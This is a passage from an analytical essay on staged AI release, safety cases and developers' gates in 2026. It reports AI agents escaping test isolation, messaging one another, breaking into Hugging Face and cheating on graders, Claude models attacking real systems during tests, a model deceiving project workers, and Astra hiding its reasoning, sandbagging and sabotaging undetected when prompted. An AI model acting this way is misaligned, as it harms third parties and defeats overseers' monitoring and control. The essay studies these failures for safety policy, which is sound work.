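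The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It introduced a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. The policy also introduced a *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, which explains what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how high the overall risk is. The report must also describe any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts review the report in some circumstances.

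By April, Anthropic had met two modest roadmap goals: to launch a set of ambitious security projects and to write an internal report on data retention. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also records a more substantial goal, to build an internal method that would find as many ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, but it completed the goal in October 2026. If it had failed, nothing in the goal itself would have stopped Anthropic from releasing its next model.

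Version 3.1 of the policy, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic can pause even where the policy does not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between regular reports. As of October, Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

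Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic chose to pause anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume when it chooses, and outsiders can't tell in advance what would make it do either.

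### The argument over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, published a personal defence of version 3.0 on the day it appeared. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and thought that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy had always allowed for revision, including when other developers made no similar commitments, but accepted that many people had understood it as a binding promise to stop and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

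Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed that if Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, it was right to announce this beforehand. But Mowshowitz still considered the promises broken, and argued that because people had relied on them, breaking them would make it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for companies and governments to coordinate in future. Chris Painter of METR had a different worry, telling Time that without definite thresholds that trigger action, danger could rise slowly without setting off an alarm at any one moment.

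Much of this dispute depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise when doing so became expensive. Suppose the next stage would carry a 3% risk without adequate safeguards, and there was an even chance the company would hold it back as promised. The promise would have lowered the risk to 1.5%, while people who trusted it completely would have thought the risk was zero. Dropping the promise openly corrects their mistake but raises the risk to 3%. If the company would never have kept the promise, dropping it openly corrects the mistake without adding risk.

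Nobody can observe that probability, and the ASL-3 episode provides little evidence about it, because Anthropic says it met the standard at reasonable cost. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which compliance might have required it to stop. The case for the rewrite is strongest for requirements that no company could meet alone, and weaker for the pause, which a company can always carry out by itself, though doing so would hurt its business and perhaps its influence.

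Version 3.0 also removed the conditional pause that Hubinger's defence had relied on in the 2023 dispute, and the Risk Reports brought Anthropic closer to the risk assessment Campos had asked for. Anthropic says the reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. To bound the total risk, it would also need to set a limit in advance that the figure must not exceed.

| Policy | Evidence from the previous stage | What counts as enough | Total risk |
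|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 | Used in Risk Reports, with no minimum record | Anthropic's judgement of the argument, with outside review in some cases | Assessed across models, without a fixed limit |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A source of information, with no minimum record | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | No minimum record | A safety case that leaves a risk the company accepts | None stated |

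None of the three companies requires the last release to have lasted a certain time, reached a certain number of users or resolved a particular question. OpenAI cautions that strong safeguards may be needed even against a harm that has never happened, which fits the finding that a short safe record is weak evidence about rare events. Past work does make the next gate easier to pass. Staff can reuse safeguards from earlier releases, and a modified version of a model that was below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly.

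### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had reached this threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its progress, and had not observed such an effect from its current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the report's assessment covers a single model, while the filing's covers where Anthropic's research is heading.

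A company can close a gate earlier if it acts on a forecast instead of waiting for a measurement. In OpenAI's framework, for example, one of the two tests for the Critical level of self-improvement is whether AI has made a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. If OpenAI took three months to confirm this fivefold acceleration, it would gain 15 months' worth of progress, at the 2024 rate, before the gate closed. The other test, a research agent better than any human scientist, is meant to give earlier notice.

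Outsiders can hardly check a forecast, and a company could just as easily use one to put off a determination. Anthropic's announcement was at least against its immediate interest, because the company was trying to sell shares at the time.

### Safety cases

A capability threshold lets a developer proceed until tests find a dangerous ability, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show first that the system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to "a given context", so a case that justifies release to 200 security teams may not justify release to the public.

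Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, argues from eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four further claims support it, based on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training the current models received, and tests of those models. Most of these supporting claims are weaker, with wording such as "somewhat unlikely".

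Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose an analyst begins with a 20% probability that a model is severely misaligned, and each of four findings is three times as likely if the model is sound. If the findings are independent, the probability falls to about 0.3%. If a misaligned model could produce all four by recognising tests and behaving well in them, they count as one finding, and the probability falls only to 7.7%. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Such sudden changes would also weaken the argument from earlier models.

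In 2026, OpenAI moved towards safety cases and an earlier gate. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model is rewarded for successful actions, was on hold. Staff would first train and test models at a smaller scale, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This is a fully staged scheme, because a small stage has to produce evidence before a larger one may start. OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

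OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 28 September, the company published guidelines for such decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but it calls this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities that emerge in AI models make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

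*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The documents must cover alignment during training, the isolated environments in which models run, and live monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

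The dissenting report and the vetoes make it harder for an underestimated risk to get past the gate. In the earlier example, about 16% of stages with a true risk of 2% passed a 1% limit by luck. If three people made independent estimates and any of them could stop the stage, only about 0.4% would pass. The reviewers at OpenAI read the same case and work for the same company, so their errors will be far from independent, and the real improvement will be smaller. The dissenting report helps most if its writer runs new tests rather than only rereading the old ones.

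These guidelines are much stricter than the 2025 framework, which generally required safeguards against severe harm during development only for Critical models, although High models already needed security controls. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal use and external release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. But OpenAI was still implementing the September guidelines when it published them, and the judges are its own executives. The guidelines also share the main gap in the older policies, since each reviewer with a veto has to decide privately how much risk is too much.

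### When tests cannot rule out danger

Tests of advanced models increasingly end without a clear answer. Within a few months in 2025, three developers reported nearly the same inconclusive finding about biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold. In July, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability anyway. In August, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold, but needed more research to tell whether it had reached the Critical Capability Level itself. All three released their models with additional safeguards.

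This is a good rule when adequate safeguards exist. The safeguards are already there if the model is dangerous, and if it turns out to be harmless, the developer has wasted some money and annoyed some users with unnecessary refusals. The developer doesn't have to determine whether the model is dangerous, which might take a year of laboratory work.

The rule that "cannot rule out" counts as "yes" is much harder to follow when nobody has the safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical ability in its forthcoming model Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had it. Under the 2025 framework, once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Following the rule could therefore stop the programme, which gives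 a company a strong reason to look for a different reading of the evidence or to write the missing standard quickly.

Anthropic handled its older threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, differently. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. The report did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

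OpenAI has a more definite rule for alarms during training. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The September guidelines also call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The burden of proof is therefore on the people who want to continue the run. The 2025 framework has no such default for a capability test that remains inconclusive. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more research or decide on the evidence it has.

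## Phased release in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model because it was unusually good at hacking. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Nine weeks later, it released a public model of the same class. OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August and began releasing it on 3 September. Both companies explained their decisions as they went, so outsiders can compare each step with the evidence and rules the company had at the time.

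### Mythos Preview's first users

Anthropic's staff were the first to use Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it showed early signs of very strong abilities during training, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

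One day was not long enough to find everything. Anthropic later reported finding oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate Mythos Preview's abilities. It had also seen its models take clearly forbidden actions in rare cases and, even more rarely, apparently hide them. In further tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

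On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Instead it started Project Glasswing, in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

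Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this restriction, as Anthropic notes in a footnote to the system card. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. That assessment did not include cyberattacks by users. Anthropic thought this danger serious enough to withhold its best model, though a policy about catastrophe arguably need not cover smaller dangers. However sensible the April decision was, it was not a gate, because no stated rule had required it.

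When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, the policy required it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critique of the release, points out that launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April. Whether this broke the rule depends on the meaning of "publicly deploy", which the policy did not define. For some models used only inside the company, Anthropic had 30 days to publish after determining that the rule applied, but no deadline for making that determination.

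Much of this is nitpicking, according to the critique itself. But giving the model to companies that run much of the internet's software was a large step up from using it in Anthropic's own offices, and the rule did not make clear whether Anthropic could take that step before publishing its reasons.

### What Glasswing could show

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Finding flaws reduces the danger only if somebody repairs them, and Anthropic noted that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If defenders had repaired 3,000 of 10,000 flaws by the time attackers got a similar model, the attackers could still find the other 7,000. Anthropic's published conditions for a wider release did not require partners to repair any particular share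 of the flaws first.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that releasing such abilities to everyone would require "highly robust safeguards" against misuse for hacking. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed these safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

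In April, Anthropic was already planning to develop safeguards that would allow wider use of models of this class, and to introduce new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough*. The public therefore knew beforehand what kind of condition Anthropic would apply, but not which tests the safeguards had to pass or how often they could fail.

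One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model.

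Anthropic can't have developed the safeguards in a week. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. Government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. So the safeguards were probably well advanced when Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had yet to develop such safeguards. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the last tests showed the safeguards were good enough or Anthropic accepted weaker ones than it had intended.

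Glasswing contributed little to this evidence. The partners used Mythos Preview for the security work that Fable's safeguards were meant to block, so their experience could not show whether those safeguards would work. The 150 newer partners also had only a week before the public release. Most of the evidence came from the testers, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help).

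Suppose the testers spent 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. By the rule of three, people working as they did would find one less than once per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. If attackers then spent 10,000 hours on the public model, up to ten discoveries would still be consistent with the tests. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It relied on making such methods require a lot of effort and on catching people who used them. To help it investigate, it required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days.

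### A release withdrawn after three days

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic tested this and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

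Neither Anthropic nor the government had published a rule on how serious a bypass had to be before a model was withdrawn. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. When the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of defenders on 26 June, Fortune (2026) found it unclear what the government had required of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

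Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find. Such a score could become the basis of a rule for reversing a release. The first proposal included a commitment to immediate countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, but no score at which a developer should withdraw a model.

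Anthropic kept the same division in its next release. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's troubles began with several research models it never meant to release, which it was training to act as agents in May and June 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to reach the internet and to leave one another messages, neither of which OpenAI had enabled. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later trouble did not know of it or did not see how much it mattered.

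In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service, closed a known route and restarted the cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to pass a difficult hacking test. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part in the break-in two days later.

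METR's independent review found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI had received smaller warnings before the incident it called a "warning shot". It did not properly follow up on the one in late May, and its repair in July failed immediately, which left the danger in place.

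The tests encouraged this behaviour. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer on 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Many already had the right answer by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

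### Testing as a stage with its own risk

Developers switch off safeguards in some tests to find out the most a model can do, which can make a test more dangerous than a release. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems during the same hacking test. These attempts could be more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. On such tasks, one run without them could therefore carry as much risk of a break-in as 100 runs with them.

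Some safeguards can stay on without spoiling the measurement. A monitor that only watches the model and alerts someone when it leaves its task need not make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI had such monitors, but they were not running on these tests. It calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, although this takes considerable computing power.

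Other developers' tests also reached the outside world. Meta disclosed in August that a model under development had broken into another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test. An article posted by the office of a member of the US Congress (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes this case and mentions that AISI found a Mythos model trying to deceive people working on an open-source project. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed a similar breakout by its Gemini models.

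On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In September, Anthropic assessed its own four cases and judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

A model needs no skill to get online through a misconfigured test set-up, and such a mistake becomes likely when a company runs many tests. If one set-up in 500 is accidentally open to the internet, a developer with 1,000 independent set-ups has an 86% chance that at least one is open. Stricter checks can lower that rate, but outside testers need them too. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to the outside partners who test its models.

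A risk budget should therefore include the testing that comes before any release. In the earlier example, the developer had a total limit of 1% and allowed 0.3% for each of three releases. If the tests before the first release carried a further 0.5% risk, the total could reach 1.4% even if every release stayed within its share. Testing also needs its own gate, with a rule on what containment must be in place before the safeguards are removed.

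### From the break-in to Astra's release

OpenAI's response to the break-in affected Astra's development, though Astra was not involved in the break-in. The table lists the main decisions, what OpenAI had learned by the time of each one, and the limit it applied.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What OpenAI had learned | Limit it applied | Was the limit fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | Restart cybersecurity tests | Agents had reached the internet and disrupted a service | Test agents must stay isolated | Yes, but the rules on approving a restart needed clarifying |
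| After the break-in | Pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks and hold the largest run for longer | Agents could escape and attack other companies | OpenAI's judgement that its controls were too weak | No |
| 7 August | Slow work on Astra | Tests and experts could not rule out Critical cyber ability | The Critical threshold | Yes |
| 28 August | Restart the held run | New controls were in place | New safety and security requirements | No, OpenAI wrote them after the break-in |
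| 1 September | Rate Astra Critical | Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software | The Critical threshold | Yes |
| 3 September | Begin the release | Astra refused more harmful requests and respected limits better than Sol | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The wording was, but no amount of risk |

The decision on 7 August is the clearest example of a gate in either company's releases. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, based on a few days of tests and the views of experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements without waiting to confirm that the model was Critical, which took another 25 days.

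OpenAI was less clear about the largest training run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. OpenAI said on 18 August that this run had to wait for evidence from smaller ones. It was still on hold on 26 August and restarted on 28 August. When OpenAI announced the restart, it cited the new safety and security requirements but gave no results from the smaller runs. It is therefore unclear whether those runs had shown what OpenAI wanted to know, or whether the controls alone were enough.

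The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than Sol, and during it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

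OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting on 3 September with organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A first stage of only a few days could reveal obvious faults but was unlikely to reveal rare ones. OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for longer, limiting them to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. Anthropic had similarly released most of Fable 5's abilities to the public and reserved the rest for trusted users.

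### How good was the evidence for release?

To release Astra, OpenAI needed evidence that the model would neither help attackers nor attack anyone on its own. To test whether it would attack on its own, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the break-in, along with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just blocked one of its actions.

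The strength of these clean records as evidence depends on the number of tests. The tests also closely resembled the failure OpenAI had just studied, and OpenAI had targeted the same kinds of behaviour in training. Good results therefore suggest that the repair worked for that failure, but they are weaker evidence about other failures. OpenAI warned that future incidents might not resemble this one.

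OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which monitors flagged more serious misbehaviour about half as often in Astra as in Sol. This is a useful improvement per task, but if users gave Astra three times as many tasks as Sol, the total number of these flags would still rise by about half. A model that is better at hacking could also do more harm each time it misbehaves.

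The most worrying result in the same document is that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI had not seen it do this unprompted in ordinary use, and it seemed to have difficulty hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require.

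This weakens the other evidence, because researchers partly rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it behaved well only because it had recognised a test. OpenAI had also made monitoring of that reasoning one of its main protections after July. It took the decline seriously and continued to investigate, but it released the model anyway because it judged that better alignment and several layers of safeguards made up for the decline. That judgement may have been right, but OpenAI's framework has no scale that anyone could use to check it.

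### Did the gates work?

The case that developers made each stage justify the risk of the next rests mostly on OpenAI's handling of Astra in August. OpenAI had published its Critical threshold long before Astra came near it, acted on it while the evidence was still uncertain, and accepted delays to its most important research. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk. In April, Anthropic had also given up immediate sales of its best model, though no rule required it to.

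The case against phased release begins in May. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their limits before July, and neither the first signs nor the outage led the company to stop its tests for long. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counted at least three escapes in three weeks before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. The break-in also happened below the threshold that was supposed to trigger strict safeguards during development. The research model chiefly responsible was comparable in scale to Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical.

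Staging is supposed to produce warnings that do limited harm. The July break-in did limited harm, but OpenAI had not limited it by design. The agents had deep access to another company's systems and used it to look for ways to pass a test. The containment that failed to keep them off the internet would not have stopped them if they had been pursuing something more destructive. The limited harm was therefore partly luck, and the break-in shouldn't count as a small stage that worked as planned.

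The speed of the release is weaker evidence of failure. Astra came out just over six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and a longer wait would have reduced the risk only if OpenAI had used it to learn or repair something. Within a few weeks, a company can isolate its test machines and turn on monitors it already has, but it will find it much harder to establish that a stronger model will stay within its limits, especially when the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

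The slowdown probably made both Astra and the research behind it safer, but it did not settle whether the new controls were strong enough to resume the largest run. OpenAI responded to another warning about a month after that restart, when it paused training again over its agents' behaviour on US government websites. However, the requirements it had relied on in August had not prevented that behaviour.

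## Paying for the next stage's safety work

OpenAI said its new controls after the July break-in came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". A staged scheme has to make investments like this repeatedly, using the money, computing power and labour that each stage brings in. AI models supply a growing share of that labour. How much the developer must invest in safeguards before the next stage depends on how fast the danger grows.

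### A lead that shrinks

Suppose we could measure the strength of a developer's safeguards and the hazard of its systems on one scale, set so that a stage's risk just reaches its limit when the two are equal. If safeguards grow by a factor a at each stage and hazard by a factor b, then after k stages

ratio of safeguards to hazard = starting ratio × (a/b)ᵏ

In the following example, safeguards start 50% ahead and grow 20% per stage, while hazard grows 30%.

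| Stages completed | Safeguards | Hazard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 180 | 130 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 216 | 169 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 259 | 220 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 311 | 286 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 373 | 371 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 448 | 483 | 0.93 |

Safeguards stay ahead of hazard for five stages and fall behind at the sixth, although by then they are three times as strong as at the start. Starting 100% ahead instead of 50% would add only three stages. A pause that let safeguards grow another 20% while hazard stayed constant would add two. Safeguards stay ahead indefinitely only if they grow at least as fast as hazard.

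Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so developers rely on proxies. One proxy for hazard is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each developer would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. That rule would cover both sides of the ratio. But pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which could make a model much better at hacking without changing its loss.

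A developer can measure its safeguards by the hours testers need to find a jailbreak, or by the share of simulated attacks its monitors catch. Anthropic's roadmap goal of matching its bug bounty hunters was a measure of this kind. But these proxies don't convert into one another. If jailbreaks take twice as long to find and the model is twice as good at hacking, nobody knows whether the lead has grown or shrunk. Spending is easier to count, but it measures effort rather than how strong the safeguards are.

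### Who gives up the computing power

A developer can take computing power, or compute, for safety research from its customers or from the research that makes models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources in a mathematical model of a single developer. The model covers 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. At full speed, the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The model assumes a 75% probability of losing control of AI at this speed, based on a judgement in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

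In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later hazards by the same proportion. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the developer studies models already in use. The other half depends on safety compute, with diminishing returns, so doubling that compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Half of the full-speed hazard builds up month by month, and the other half comes with each gain in capability.

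Under these assumptions, the lead shrinks. At full speed, a given gain in capability is nine times as dangerous at the end of the period as at the start, even after accounting for what safety research has achieved.

A regulator then looks for the split of compute that gives the lowest risk, while limiting how much service customers lose and without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. The table shows the best results Gan found in the main case, in which customers can use all the compute freed when capability research finishes.

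| Plan | Limit on service lost during development | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% of compute on safety | None lost | 75% |
| 14.8% on safety throughout, taken from customers | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| Over a third on safety at first, falling to 5%, taken from customers | 11.5% | 51.0% |
| Shares that change over time, with some cuts to capability research | 34.5% | 33.9% |
| Shares that change over time, with larger cuts to capability research | 69.1% | 21.1% |

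Early safety work achieves more because the knowledge it produces protects against the risks of every later stage. Customers also give up less, since the developer has less compute at that point and its models are weaker. This is a problem for anyone who plans to pay for each stage's safeguards out of the previous stage's revenue, because the money arrives too late to do the most good. A developer who took the result seriously would spend investors' money on safety before the first large release.

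Taking a little compute from capability research lowers risk about 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because each new level of capability then arrives after more safety learning. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed up at the end. In the main case, where only a small loss of service is allowed, this delay outweighs the extra reduction in risk, so it is better to take the compute from customers. Capability research becomes the better source if customers could not use the freed compute, or if research already takes more than about 64% of the total. Gan points out that, according to Anthropic's share filing, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. By that figure, the compute should come from capability research, although the 73% also includes free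 users and internal use.

Extra safety research is not always worth the compute it uses. If it produced no knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research would raise the risk, because the developer would spend longer at each dangerous level. If it were a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, developing at full speed would carry a risk of 97.9%, and raising safety research's share of compute to 14.5% would lower this only to 96.8%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a developer deciding whether to fund more of it can't be sure that it will lower the risk.

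Gan also examines whether a regulator could fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. The test uses 13 versions of the safety technology and compares a fixed split chosen without this knowledge with the best fixed split chosen with it. In the ten versions where safety work does not also make models more capable, risk is at most 0.28 percentage points higher under the uninformed split. In the other three, where it does, risk is up to 5.9 points higher in the main case with the 11.5% limit. Safety work causes less delay and costs customers less in those three versions, so an informed regulator would have chosen more of it.

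That is a good argument for committing early, but the model assumes that somebody can observe how the developer uses its compute and enforce the split. It also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, and it leaves out rivals' reactions.

The 75% is a judgement, so the proportional reduction in risk is more useful than the absolute level. If full speed carried a 5% risk instead, the plan that starts with over a third of compute on safety would reduce it to 2.6%. In this model, devoting a lot of compute to safety early roughly halves a small risk. A developer that limits total risk to 1% would need a full-speed risk of slightly under 2%, or much better safeguards than Gan assumes.

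### What companies actually spend

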